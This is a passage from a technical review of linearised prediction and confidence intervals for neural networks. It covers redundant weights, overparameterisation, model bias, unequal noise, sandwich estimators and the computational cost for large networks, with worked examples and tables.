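All of these tests measure linearity between the starting weights and the trained ones. For the interval to be accurate, the network has to be close to linear only around the trained weights, over the weight changes that different noise would have caused, which may be a much shorter distance. A network can therefore fail the kernel test and still have accurate linearised intervals. Similarly, *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) describes the linear approximation as often failing over a full training run at finite width but working well for fine-tuning, where the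 weights of an already trained network change little. This makes local linearity plausible for large networks but does not establish it for any particular one. Kernel tests from the starting weights do not provide the rigorous assessment of accuracy that Rivals and Personnaz called an open problem in 2000, when they suggested studying the curvature of the networks' own output surfaces.

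## Redundant weights and networks with more weights than data

The linearised interval requires M to be invertible. M has no inverse when the network has superfluous hidden units or more weights than data points. A network can also have many separate weight vectors that compute the same function, but this does not cause a problem for the interval.

### Swapped units and flipped signs

A network with four tanh units in one hidden layer has 4! = 24 orderings of its units and 2⁴ = 16 choices of sign, so 384 weight vectors give exactly the same output. If the network has no superfluous units, these vectors are isolated points in weight space.

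A matrix T that swaps units or flips signs turns one of these vectors into another. As with relabelled weights, T cancels out of the leverage, so all 384 give the same interval. For tanh units TᵀT = I, so the interval is the same even with weight decay. Weihs and Jastrow note that flipping the signs of a logistic unit also adds the unit's old output weight to the network's output bias. The matrix for that change does not satisfy TᵀT = I, so a penalty that includes the output bias treats the two versions differently.

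Hwang and Ding's proof, which Allende and colleagues outline, divides the weight space into regions linked by such transformations. In one region, the estimated weights are approximately normally distributed around the true weights. The transformations do not change the output, so its variance for large N is the same in every region. The interval is therefore valid whichever solution training reaches.

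Besides the conditions on noise and inputs given earlier, the theorem requires that

- the number of hidden units is known, and none of them is superfluous;
- the inputs come from a distribution that covers the whole input space;
- the true weights lie inside a bounded region, and training finds the global minimum there;
- the output unit is linear, and the hidden units' response curves, their slopes, x times their slopes and a constant are linearly independent functions.

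The last condition makes M invertible. The functions it lists are, up to constant factors, the columns of J. If M were singular in the limit of infinite data, some nontrivial linear combination of these functions would be zero at every input. Logistic units satisfy the condition.

Knowing the number of hidden units is the hardest condition to meet in practice. Allende and colleagues argue that we can assume without loss of generality that the true network has no superfluous units, because they could be deleted. This holds for the true function, but the user has to choose the size of the fitted network without knowing that function.

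### Units the network does not need

*Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks* (2023) lists three ways in which a hidden unit can be superfluous. Each leaves a mark on J:

- **The unit's output weight is zero.** Its input weights have no effect, so their columns in J are zero.
- **The unit's input is constant.** Its output weight and its bias do the same job as the network's output bias, so their columns are proportional.
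- **Two units have the same input, up to sign.** The columns for their output weights are equal, up to sign, and those for their input weights are proportional.

In each case the equivalent weight vectors form a continuous set. *Asymptotics for regression models under loss of identifiability* (2013) gives the example of a two-unit network fitted to data whose true function needs only one unit. For instance, the network a₁·tanh(b₁x) + a₂·tanh(b₂x) matches the curve 2·tanh(x) from the six-point example if b₁ = b₂ = 1 and a₁ + a₂ = 2. It also matches if a₁ = 2, b₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, whatever b₂ is.

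M is singular at all these weights. A common substitute for its inverse is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse M⁺, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues of M and leaves the zero ones at zero. M⁺ gives the following leverages at x = 10.

| Weights | Independent columns of J | Leverage at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit, a = 2, b = 1 | 2 | 0.887 |
| Two identical units, any a₁ + a₂ = 2 | 2 | 0.887 |
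| Second unit with a₂ = 0, b₂ = 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Second unit with a₂ = 0, b₂ = 0.5 | 3 | 38 |

All four rows describe the same curve, but when a₂ = 0 the leverage depends heavily on b₂. The data cannot determine b₂ in that case because b₂ does not affect the output.

The noise estimate also becomes harder to justify. Suppose the true mean is zero everywhere and the network is a·tanh(bx). For any fixed b, fitting a reduces the sum of squared residuals by σ² times a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom. Training also fits b, so the actual reduction is the largest of these over all values of b. This maximum does not follow the scaled chi-square distribution with either one or two degrees of freedom, so N − q is no longer the right divisor.

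It is therefore better to choose the number of units first. In *Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons*, Rynkiewicz (2008) notes that the classical justification of information criteria, which balance fit against the number of parameters, also relies on an invertible matrix, but proves that suitable criteria still select the true number of units as N grows, provided the weights are bounded.

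### Screening by condition number

With noisy data, M is more often nearly singular than exactly singular. Rivals and Personnaz describe the typical case, a saturated tanh unit, whose output is practically 1 or −1 at every training input. The column for its output weight is then constant, like the column for the output bias, and the columns for its input weights are practically zero.

To detect such networks, they compute the condition number of J, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. The condition number of M is the square of J's. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so the computed inverse of M is meaningless once the condition number of J is far above 10⁸, and they reject the network. A saturated unit may also mean that training stopped at a poor minimum, so they suggest retraining from other starting weights.

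Their industrial case is the elasticity data with 69 examples. They used statistical tests to select two of three structural descriptors of the material as inputs, then trained networks with one to four hidden units.

| Hidden units | Weights q | Mean squared residual | Condition number of J | Mean squared leave-one-out residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.052 | 10⁴ | 0.066 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.016 | 10⁵ | 0.021 |
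| 3 | 13 | 0.015 | 10⁴ | 0.17 |
| 4 | 17 | 0.012 | 10¹² | Not computed |

The screen rejects the four-unit network, and the two-unit network is chosen based on the leave-one-out residuals. The three-unit network passes the screen with a lower condition number than the two-unit network, but its leave-one-out error is eight times as large. The screen detects weights that the data cannot determine at all, but can miss a network that fits individual points too closely.

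The condition number depends on the data as well as the network. In the simulations with a rippled curve, it was 10⁶ for five hidden units with 200 points and 10¹⁵ with 30. It also depends on the units of measurement. Expressing x in nanometres instead of metres would raise the condition number in the six-point example from about 3 to over 10⁹ without changing any leverage. Rivals and Personnaz normalise the inputs and outputs in the industrial case, which largely avoids this problem.

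A low variance estimate may still be unreliable even if the network passes the screen. As with the rippled curve, the chosen network's output is almost flat over a large region with very few examples, and the estimated standard deviation there is rather small.

A user may prefer to keep a nearly singular network and apply the pseudo-inverse, but the result depends on which eigenvalues are treated as zero. Suppose M has an eigenvalue of 10⁻¹⁰ and g has a component of 0.01 in that direction. That direction adds a million to the leverage if the eigenvalue is kept and nothing if it is treated as zero.

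Weihs and Jastrow use the pseudo-inverse for this reason, in networks that sort 52 points into three classes. With three hidden units, their prediction intervals had an average length of 0.006, for outputs that represent probabilities. But when they left out each point in turn and refitted, the network misclassified three of the 52. The classes are noise-free and the networks separate them perfectly, so the intervals are probably narrow mainly because the residuals are near zero.

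### When extra weights widen the interval

Malmström, Skog and colleagues (2023) ask in *On the validity of using the delta method for calculating the uncertainty* whether redundant weights can make linearised intervals too narrow. They compare two models that are linear in their weights. One, marked here with the subscript c, has just enough weights to describe the true function, and the other has more.

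Their first theorem covers extra weights that add no flexibility. For example, a quadratic needs the terms 1, x and x², and adding a term x + 1 allows no new curves. The larger model's gradient is then g = Tᵀg_c for some matrix T with more columns than rows. The same T applies at the training inputs, so M = TᵀM_cT. Because the rows of T are independent, TT⁺ = I and the pseudo-inverse of M is T⁺M_c⁻¹(Tᵀ)⁺. Therefore

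gᵀM⁺g = g_cᵀTT⁺M_c⁻¹(Tᵀ)⁺Tᵀg_c = g_cᵀM_c⁻¹g_c,

and the variance is unchanged. This is why the two identical units in the table above have the same leverage as one unit. The degrees of freedom should also count only the independent columns of J, not all q weights.

The second theorem covers extra weights that do add flexibility, such as an x³ term. Let g_o be the gradient for the extra weights. Regressing their columns of J on the original columns gives a matrix K of coefficients, so that Kg_c is the value of g_o that the original gradient would predict. Inverting M block by block gives

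h = h_c + (g_o − Kg_c)ᵀR(g_o − Kg_c),

where R is the inverse of the matrix of squares and products of the residuals from that regression. R is positive definite, so the added term cannot be negative.

The variance can stay the same at particular inputs, although Malmström and colleagues state that it always increases. When a constant model becomes a straight line, the leverage at the average training input stays at 1/N. The average leverage over the training inputs does increase, from q_c/N to q/N.

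They conclude that the method does not underestimate the uncertainty of a model with too many weights. The larger model's interval is wider because its output varies more between data sets, so the extra width is not a safety margin. In a linear model with normal noise, the intervals for both models have exactly their nominal coverage when s² uses the correct divisor.

#### The tyre-friction simulation

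Malmström and colleagues tested both theorems on a standard formula for a tyre's traction force as a function of wheel slip. They simulated 200 measurements with slip between −0.6 and 0.6 and noise of variance 0.01, and treated a network with two hidden units and seven weights as an exact model of the curve. In an eight-weight version, one hidden unit used three weights where two were enough, and the calculated variance was the same. Adding hidden units raised the average calculated variance, and so did adding fixed sigmoid terms to a linear model.

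The simulation compares calculated variances only with each other, so it tests the algebra but not whether the intervals contain the true curve. The theorem on added flexibility assumes that the signal is very strong compared with the noise, but with the constants as printed, the true force never exceeds about 0.09 in size, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

The linear theory applies less well to surplus hidden units than to an x³ term. The columns for an x³ term do not depend on the noise, but those for a surplus hidden unit do, because they depend on its input weights, which the noise determines. This is why the leverage in the six-point example is 1.5 in one case and 38 in another.

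The theorem also needs q to be much smaller than N. Malmström and colleagues divide the sum of squared residuals by N, so their noise estimate averages σ²(1 − q/N). The average calculated variance over the training inputs is then

σ²(q/N)(1 − q/N).

This increases with q until there are half as many weights as data points, then decreases to zero at q = N. Dividing by N − q removes this decrease as long as q is below N.

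### More weights than data

When q exceeds N, M is always singular, because N gradients cannot span q dimensions. At least q − N directions in weight space leave every training output unchanged to first order. The usual noise estimate also fails, because its divisor N − q is negative and the training residuals can vanish. Even with a separate estimate of σ², the usual leverage formula still fails because M has no inverse.

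The smallest example has one observation and two weights, with J = (1, 0). The observation determines the first weight, apart from noise, and carries no information about the second. At a new input with g = (0, 1), the output is simply the second weight. The possible variances for that output are:

| Method | Variance at the training input | Variance at the new input |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-inverse | σ² | 0 |
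| Frequentist formula with weight decay | σ²/(1 + λ)² | 0 |
| Bayesian formula with weight decay | σ²/(1 + λ) | σ²/λ |

The zeros are correct as variances between data sets, but they leave out the bias, which is as large as the true second weight if training starts from zero. If that weight is 2σ, a 95% prediction interval based on the known σ and zero leverage contains a new observation 48% of the time. The pseudo-inverse also makes the prediction interval 41% wider at the training input than at the input about which the data provide no information.

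The first theorem of Malmström and colleagues assumes that the data determine the smaller model completely, so that any direction in weight space the data leave undetermined has no effect on the output at any input. The theorem does not apply here, because the second weight has no effect at the training input but a large one at the new input.

An alternative interval runs from the lowest to the highest output among all weights that fit the data acceptably. *Pointwise confidence estimation in the non-linear ℓ²-regularized least squares* (2025) describes such intervals as vacuous for networks with too many weights. In the example, the interval is unbounded because any value of the second weight fits the observation equally well.

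The Bayesian variance of σ²/λ is finite only because the prior variance is finite. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) shows that, under the Laplace approximation, the weights keep their prior covariance in every direction that leaves the training outputs unchanged. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) adds that all the probability spread along these directions comes from the prior. The interval at the new input therefore reflects an assumption that the training data have not tested.

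A large network has many such directions. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) warns that together they often make intervals far too wide when random weights are passed through the full network, and omits them. In the two-weight example, omitting them would give zero again.

### Uncertainty from the tangent kernel

Recent methods for large networks measure the part of g that the pseudo-inverse discards. They use the empirical tangent kernel, which is JJᵀ at the trained weights and can be invertible when M is not. The Bayesian variance can be written as

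(σ²/λ)(gᵀg − gᵀJᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹Jg).

The term gᵀg is what the prior alone would give, and the subtracted term is the reduction due to the training data. If λ and σ² both shrink towards zero while the prior variance σ²/λ stays fixed, the expression in brackets becomes the squared distance from g to the space spanned by the training gradients, as Ananth and Yue (2026) show in *AdaptNTK*. In the two-weight example this distance is 0 at the training input and 1 at the new one.

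Ananth and Yue use the version with λ for networks that predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. On held-out configurations of four molecules, its rank correlation with the size of the force error was 0.68, compared with 0.64 for the disagreement among three separately trained networks. Comparing the gradient with the training gradients therefore helps predict which errors will be large. But a rank correlation does not test whether the intervals have the right width, and Ananth and Yue set the scale separately by recalibration.

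*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) uses gᵀg alone, as the variance of the output when every weight has independent errors of the same size. Training affects this measure only through the fitted weights. In the two-weight example, the measure is 1 at both inputs, so it does not distinguish the input with data from the one without.

Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, obtain the squared distance by sampling. They linearise the trained network, add random noise of variance γ² to every weight, and train the linearised network on the original data from these noisy weights. Gradient descent moves the weights only within the space spanned by the training gradients, so it leaves the part of the noise outside that space unchanged. Repeating this gives an ensemble whose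 members all fit the training data and whose variance at a new input is γ² times the squared distance.

Wilson and colleagues say that this avoids the artificial prior of Laplace methods. But the result is the limit of the Bayesian variance above, with γ² in place of σ²/λ, and the user still has to choose γ. They tested the method on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, with a gap in the middle. Its bands of three standard deviations contained the true curve, as did those from the linearised Laplace approximation. On three standard regression data sets, its average calibration error was at most 0.002, against 0.002 to 0.011 for ensembles of separately trained networks.

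*Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* presents a frequentist method that uses one auxiliary network to remove the variation due to random starting weights. It then builds confidence intervals from as few as four trained networks, with coverage that is exact in the limit. In the two-weight example, removing that variation would make the prediction reproducible but would not reveal the second weight.

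*Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) builds on the linearised variance of Rivals and Personnaz and separates uncertainty due to noise from uncertainty due to limited training data. At the new input in the example, the error of the fitted output comes entirely from the missing data.

For a modern network with more weights than data, the interval depends on a scale for the weight directions that the training data don't constrain. Held-out data can be used to set this scale, but they mostly test it at inputs similar to the training inputs. Suppose that σ = 1 in the two-weight example and that a held-out input has gradient (1, 0.1). Under the formula of Wilson and colleagues, with noise added, doubling γ from 1 to 2 widens the prediction interval there by 1.5%, which a calibration test would hardly detect. At the input with gradient (0, 1), the same change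 widens the interval by 58%.

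## Wrong models and unequal noise

A network can have an invertible M and little curvature and still give bad intervals. The leverage gᵀM⁻¹g describes how much the fitted output varies between data sets. If no function in the network family equals the true mean, the fitted output also has an error that is the same in every data set and can't be estimated from g and M. The formula also assumes the noise has the same variance at every input. When that is false, both the noise term and the weight term are wrong.

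### Variance without bias

Malmström, Skog and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic Prediction Error Variance for Feedforward Neural Networks*, split the prediction error into three parts. Let μ(x) be the true mean output, and let w* be the weights that training would reach with infinite data. The error at a new input is then

ε + [μ(x) − f(x, w*)] + [f(x, w*) − f(x, w)].

The prediction error has three parts. The first is the noise of the new observation. The second is the model error, which is zero if the model family contains the true function and otherwise stays the same however much data the user collects. The third is the estimation error, which shrinks as the sample size N grows. The linearised interval has terms for only the noise and the estimation error.

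For example, suppose we fit a straight line to data whose true mean is x², with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. With plenty of data, the fitted line is flat at 1/3, so the model error is x² − 1/3. The residuals contain this error as well as the noise, so s² approaches 0.129 instead of the noise variance, 0.04, and the 95% prediction interval is 0.33 ± 0.70 everywhere. This interval contains 96% of new observations averaged over the inputs, so a check of average coverage would not reveal that it contains only 57% at x = 1 and x = −1.

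The confidence interval does worse. With 100 points, its half-width at x = 1 is about 0.14, but the line misses the true mean there by 0.67. With 10,000 points, the half-width is 0.014 and the line still misses by 0.67.

A better noise estimate can even reduce coverage here. If the user estimates σ² from repeated measurements, the prediction interval narrows to ±0.39 and its coverage at x = 1 falls to 8%. *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (Swinburne and Perez, 2024) studies an extreme version of this problem. Its models approximate quantum chemistry calculations, which have almost no noise, and are fitted to far more data points than they have parameters. Standard formulas then give nearly zero uncertainty, although the models still make errors.

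Their remedy starts from the weights that fit one training point exactly and the other points as well as possible. For a linear model, these weights are w + M⁻¹gᵢrᵢ/hᵢ, where gᵢ, rᵢ and hᵢ are the gradient, residual and leverage of training point i. M⁻¹ and hᵢ both shrink as 1/N, so the spread of these solutions does not vanish with more data. Swinburne and Perez build their parameter distribution to cover all these solutions. They report that it predicts and bounds test errors well on data sets with a thousand features, and that training takes about twice as much computation as ordinary Bayesian regression. The efficient version applies only to linear models.

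### The same curve with 200 points and with 30

Rivals and Personnaz simulated the rippled curve with a cardinal sine, sinc(2(x + 5)), for x between −5 and 5, and noise of variance 0.010. They fitted networks of increasing size to 200 points and, separately, to 30, and each time chose the network with the lowest mean squared leave-one-out residual. The ratio in the table is this quantity divided by the mean squared training residual.

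| Hidden units | s², 200 points | Leave-one-out, 200 points | Ratio, 200 points | Leave-one-out, 30 points | Ratio, 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.0 | 0.027 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 1.1 | 0.023 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 1.1 | 0.024 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.0091 | 0.0098 | 1.1 | 43 | 6,100 |
| 5 | 0.0091 | 0.0099 | 1.2 | Rejected | – |
| 6 | 0.0091 | 0.010 | 1.2 | – | – |

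With 200 points, they chose four hidden units. The fitted output was close to the true curve, the estimated variance was close to a reference from 1,000 further simulated data sets, and the confidence interval was accurate. With 30 points, they chose the two-unit network, which is too small for this curve. The estimated variance was again close to the reference, but the confidence interval had the wrong centre over the right half of the range. The ripples there never exceed 0.1, the standard deviation of the noise, so a prediction interval would be affected much less.

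The ratio is a poor measure of curvature, but Rivals and Personnaz also use it to judge whether the network family is adequate. A ratio near 1 suggests that it is, while a ratio around 2 suggests that there were too few data and the network is probably too small. This test works only for the network that the selection procedure picks. For example, with 200 points, the one-unit network has a ratio of 1.0 but is plainly inadequate.

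The noise estimate s² gives more direct evidence. With 200 points, s² stops falling at four units, which suggests that the remaining model error is small compared with the noise. With one unit, s² is 0.014, about four standard deviations above the true σ² of 0.010. The network chosen for 30 points also has an s² of 0.014, but with 23 degrees of freedom this is only 1.5 standard deviations above σ², so even a user who knew σ² could not have concluded from s² that the network was too small.

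Malmström and colleagues measured model error and estimation error separately on a simulated tyre-friction curve with 200 points. This requires knowing the true curve, so they fitted a reference network, treated its output as the truth, added new noise and retrained 10,000 times. As the network grew from one hidden unit to four, model error fell and estimation error rose. With two units, model error was already about a tenth of estimation error, so bias would hardly have affected the intervals within the range of the data.

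### Flat regions

The two-unit network's interval was misplaced, and it was also narrow because the network's output was flat there. When a tanh unit saturates, the network's output still responds to the unit's output weight but no longer to its input weights. Once every unit has saturated, g stops changing, so the leverage is also constant and reflects only the uncertainty about the height of the plateau.

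In the six-point example, g approaches (1, 0) as x grows, so the leverage approaches the first diagonal entry of M⁻¹, which is 0.887. The leverage has that value at both x = 10 and x = 1,000. A straight line through the origin, fitted to the same six inputs, has a leverage of 9.5 at x = 10 and 95,000 at x = 1,000. The tanh network's lower leverage does not come from having more information about distant inputs. Every function in its family levels off there, and the interval is calculated as if the true function does too.

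Rivals and Personnaz give the same explanation for the low standard deviation in the nearly empty region of their elasticity data. Low leverage can therefore mean that many training points are nearby or that the output is insensitive to the weights. The positions of the training inputs distinguish the two cases. ReLU networks have a similar problem wherever all the hidden units are off, since only the output bias then affects the output. Where some units are on, the leverage usually grows with distance.

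The interval can also understate variance outside the range of the data. In the tyre simulation, the retrained networks' average prediction drifted away from the true curve there. When the networks had three hidden units, one more than the curve needed, the linearised interval also failed to capture how much their predictions varied.

### One noise estimate for all inputs

Suppose the network family is right, but the noise has a standard deviation of 1 over half of the inputs and 2 over the other half. With plenty of data, s² approaches the average variance, 2.5, and the 95% prediction interval has a half-width of 3.1 everywhere. It contains 99.8% of new observations in the quiet half and 88% in the noisy half, or 94% overall. Simple conformal calibration would stretch all the intervals by the same factor until overall coverage is 95%, but coverage would still be 99.9% in the quiet half and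 90% in the noisy half.

*Tight Prediction Intervals Using Expanded Interval Minimization* (Su, Ting and Ansel, 2018) left the linearised interval out of its comparison for this reason. Its data were sale prices of internet domain names and release years of songs, and the variance differed substantially between types of example.

Unequal noise also changes the uncertainty of the weights. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the N noise variances σᵢ². Training still minimises the plain squared error, so the weight error is still about M⁻¹Jᵀε, but its covariance is now

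M⁻¹JᵀDJM⁻¹ = M⁻¹(Σ σᵢ²gᵢgᵢᵀ)M⁻¹.

If all the variances equal σ², the middle matrix is σ²M and the expression reduces to σ²M⁻¹. Otherwise the user has to estimate the middle matrix. One squared residual is a very poor estimate of one variance, but the middle matrix is a sum over all the points, so the errors largely average out when N is much larger than q. Replacing each σᵢ² with rᵢ² gives the residual-based sandwich covariance. The variance of the output at a new input is then

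Σ aᵢ²rᵢ², where aᵢ = gᵀM⁻¹gᵢ.

Here aᵢ is how much the output at x changes when the observation at training point i changes by one unit. Imbens and Kolesar associate this estimator mainly with White (1980) and also cite Eicker (1967) and Huber (1967).

Rivals and Personnaz tested a different sandwich estimator on single tanh units, s²H⁻¹MH⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of half the sum of squared errors. It pools all the residuals into one s², so it cannot respond to noise that varies with the input. Replacing H with M reduces it to s²M⁻¹. They mention that sandwich estimators are known to be robust to incorrect models, but they did not test this. They also state that their linearised interval is not valid under unequal noise, and suggest retraining on resampled data instead if the data set is large enough.

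Both changes are necessary when the model is wrong. The residuals no longer average to zero at each input, so H does not approach M, and the full form of the covariance is H⁻¹(Σ rᵢ²gᵢgᵢᵀ)H⁻¹. Malmström and colleagues derive the large-N version of this formula, but in their computations they use the simpler covariance for a correct model.

*Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Brown and colleagues, 2019) points out that White's estimator remains consistent when the true mean is not linear, but only if the inputs are treated as random. The straight line fitted to x² shows why. A sample with more inputs near x = 1 than near x = −1 tilts the line upwards, so the fit would vary between data sets even without noise. With 100 points, the slope has a standard error of 0.035 if the inputs stay fixed and 0.073 if they vary too. The formula s²M⁻¹ gives 0.062, while White's estimator approaches 0.073,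 the correct value for varying inputs.

### How well the sandwich works

In the six-point example, suppose the noise variance is 0.10 at x = ±2 and 0.01 at the other four inputs, which keeps the average at 0.04. The table gives the average of each variance estimate over many data sets, in the linear approximation.

| | x = 1 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True variance of the fitted output | 0.0038 | 0.080 |
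| Equal-noise formula, s²h | 0.0085 | 0.030 |
| Sandwich with rᵢ² | 0.0027 | 0.040 |
| Sandwich with rᵢ²/(1 − hᵢ) | 0.0041 | 0.076 |
| Sandwich with rᵢ²/(1 − hᵢ)² | 0.0063 | 0.144 |

The equal-noise formula gives more than twice the true variance at x = 1 and less than half of it at x = 10. The plain sandwich estimate gets the contrast between the two inputs about right but is too small at both, because the model fits part of the noise and so leaves residuals that are too small. Dividing each squared residual by 1 − hᵢ corrects most of this. Dividing by (1 − hᵢ)² instead, which is equivalent to using leave-one-out residuals, overcorrects when leverages are this high.

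*Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* uses the leave-one-out version of the sandwich, with M + λI in place of M in the outer matrices, and compares it with the equal-noise formula on networks fitted to sin(x)/x. When the noise was concentrated around x = 0, the equal-noise variance was too small there and too large elsewhere, while the sandwich closely matched a simulation with 100 new data sets. When the noise was equal but there were few training points near x = 0, the equal-noise formula matched simulations that changed only the noise. When the inputs changed too, the sandwich captured the variation, but the equal-noise formula severely understated it.

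In small samples the t-value is also a problem. At x = 10 in the six-point example, the points at x = ±2 account for nearly all of the variance estimate, and their residuals have a correlation of 0.98. The estimate therefore has about one degree of freedom instead of four, and the 95% t-value should be near 12.7 instead of 2.78. Imbens and Kolesar recommend routinely adjusting the degrees of freedom.

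### A meaning under weaker assumptions

Schmitt and colleagues show that the sandwich also measures how sensitive the output is to individual data points. Suppose the user reduces the weight of training point i in the sum of squares from 1 to 1 − κ, for some small κ, and lets training settle again. The fitted weights move by about −κH⁻¹gᵢrᵢ, so the output at x moves by −κgᵀH⁻¹gᵢrᵢ. Squaring this, dividing by κ² and adding up over all the training points gives

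gᵀH⁻¹(Σ rᵢ²gᵢgᵢᵀ)H⁻¹g,

which is the sandwich variance. Statisticians call this calculation the infinitesimal jackknife. Setting κ = 1 removes the point entirely, and in a linear model rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) then replaces rᵢ.

A version of the bootstrap leads to the same formula. It randomly changes each point's weight to 1 + κ or 1 − κ, then trains the network until it converges again. The variance of the network's output over these random weights, divided by κ², approaches the sandwich variance as κ shrinks. At κ = 1, each point counts either twice or not at all, so the network trains on a random half of the data.

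Both derivations assume that training has converged to a local minimum with an invertible Hessian and that the second derivatives are bounded. They do not require a correct network family, equal noise or a global minimum, so the sandwich still describes how the prediction would respond to small changes in the data when the usual justification for an interval fails. However, an interval based on it may not contain the true mean 95% of the time.

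Real retraining may also behave differently from these small adjustments. *The Infinitesimal Jackknife and Combinations of Models* (2022) reports that such variance estimates perform poorly for neural networks. It cites training that stops short of the global minimum, and the extra variation from random starting weights, random batches and early stopping. The calculation follows a single minimum, but a retrained network may end up in another. The weather-forecasting experiment of Schmitt and colleagues does not resolve this question, because it used a simpler diagonal matrix instead of the sandwich.

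### What the sandwich leaves out

The sandwich corrects only the variance of the fitted output. A prediction interval also depends on the noise variance at the new input, but s² is still an average over all inputs. At x = 1 in the six-point example with unequal noise, the ordinary prediction interval is about 75% too wide, leaving aside the t-value. Using the exact variance of the fitted output would still leave it 65% too wide.

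It also leaves out bias, an objection David Freedman raised in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2009). Freedman argues that if the model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are too, and the sandwich is unlikely to help much. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may improve the variance estimate, but the parameters are probably meaningless and the bias may be large.

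The first half of this argument does not carry over well to regression with a numerical output. Freedman was mainly concerned with outcomes that are either 0 or 1, where the mean determines the variance. In regression, the mean can be exactly right while the noise varies. In the example above, this makes the equal-noise standard error at x = 10 about 40% too small. The point about parameters matters little for networks, whose individual weights rarely mean anything. The point about bias applies in full. For the line fitted to x², the sandwich gives an accurate standard error around a prediction that is 0.67 too low at x = 1.

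### Modelling the noise variance

Correcting the noise term requires an estimate of the variance as a function of the input, σ²(x). The same function can improve the fit. Dividing each residual and each row of J by σᵢ gives a problem in which all the noise has variance 1, so the user minimises Σ rᵢ²/σᵢ². This is weighted least squares. In the linear approximation, the weight covariance is the inverse of

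Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ/σᵢ²,

and the variance of the prediction error is σ²(x) plus gᵀ times this inverse times g. *CLAPS* (2025) applies the formula to the last layer of a network, with a penalty term λI added to the sum. Noisy points count for less in both the fit and the covariance.

If the variances in the six-point example are known, weighting reduces the variance of the fitted output at x = 10 from 0.080 to 0.056. The prediction intervals change more. With 1.96 in place of the t-value, the half-width goes from 0.44 to 0.23 at x = 1 and from 0.48 to 0.71 at x = 2.

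In practice the user has to learn σ²(x) from squared residuals. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* shows that the sandwich variance already contains an estimate. Dividing the sandwich variance by the leverage gives Σ aᵢ²rᵢ²/Σ aᵢ², an average of the squared residuals that gives the most weight to the points with the most influence on the output at x. In the example, using the true variances in place of the squared residuals gives 0.015 at x = 1 and 0.095 at x = 2, where the true values are 0.01 and 0.10. In the paper's test on images of handwritten digits, the training labels of one group were randomised. The ratio of the sandwich variance to the equal-noise variance was higher for an image from that group than for one from the rest 97% of the time.

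A more common approach is to train a second network to predict the squared errors of the first. In Su and colleagues' version, each network trains on a different half of the data, so the errors are held-out errors. The interval therefore needs no separate leverage term and also allows for some model error, but each network has less data to train on.

The gain can be small. Su and colleagues rescaled every method's intervals to the same coverage and compared their average widths. For domain-name prices at 90% coverage, the two-network intervals had an average width of $3,689, compared with $3,654 for a band set at a fixed percentage of the predicted price. At 70% coverage, the two-network intervals were narrower, at $2,488 compared with $2,642. Su and colleagues attribute the small gain to the assumption of normal errors, since the prices are highly asymmetric.

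A variance model also cannot distinguish noise from model error. Where the regression network misses the true mean, the variance model predicts a high variance, which widens the interval but leaves its centre in the wrong place. If the user then retrains the regression network by weighted least squares, the points in that region count for less, and the fit there can get worse.

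## Computing the interval for large networks

The formulas in the earlier sections use M or another matrix of the same size. At four bytes per number, such a matrix takes up 3 MB for the 861-parameter model of Zhan and Kitchin. A network with q = 1,000,000 weights is small by current standards, but with N = 50,000 training points, J takes up 200 GB and M 4 TB. Forming M requires about Nq², or 5 × 10¹⁶, multiplications, and inverting it requires more.

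### An exact N-by-N alternative

When a network has more weights than data points, an N-by-N matrix can do the work of M. The only requirement is a penalty λ above zero. The derivation starts from

(JᵀJ + λI)Jᵀ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI),

which holds because both sides equal JᵀJJᵀ + λJᵀ. Moving each bracket to the other side as an inverse gives

Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (M + λI)⁻¹Jᵀ.

If we multiply both sides by J on the right, the right-hand side becomes (M + λI)⁻¹M, which equals I − λ(M + λI)⁻¹. Rearranging gives a case of the matrix inversion identity:

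(M + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)[I − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹J].

At a new input, let k = Jg be the list of inner products between g and the N training gradients, and let u = (JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹k. The two penalised versions of the leverage are then

Bayesian: (gᵀg − kᵀu)/λ, frequentist: uᵀu.

The effective number of parameters p* is N − λ² trace[(JJᵀ + λI)⁻²], so s² needs no larger matrix either.

In the example, JJᵀ takes 10 GB. Forming it requires a twentieth as many multiplications as forming M, and inverting it requires about 1/8,000 as many as inverting M. The program can build JJᵀ from blocks of rows, without holding all of J in memory. But every new input needs its own k, which involves all the training gradients. The user must either keep these 200 GB of gradients on disk or go through the training data again for each batch of new inputs.

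Rounding can also make the Bayesian formula inaccurate. If gᵀg is 1,000, λ is 0.001 and the correct answer is 0.1, the two terms being subtracted in the bracket differ by 0.0001, or one part in ten million. Four-byte numbers hold only about seven significant digits, so the result would be mostly rounding error. Eight-byte numbers fix this but double the storage. The frequentist formula has no such subtraction.

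This approach also fails when N is large. With five million training points, JJᵀ would take up 100 TB. Most users of large networks therefore use an approximation, and the storage needed depends on what it keeps. The table gives figures for the million-weight network.

| What the user keeps | Storage |
|---|---|
| All of M | 4 TB |
| All of JJᵀ | 10 GB, plus access to the training gradients |
| 1,500 directions in weight space | 6 GB |
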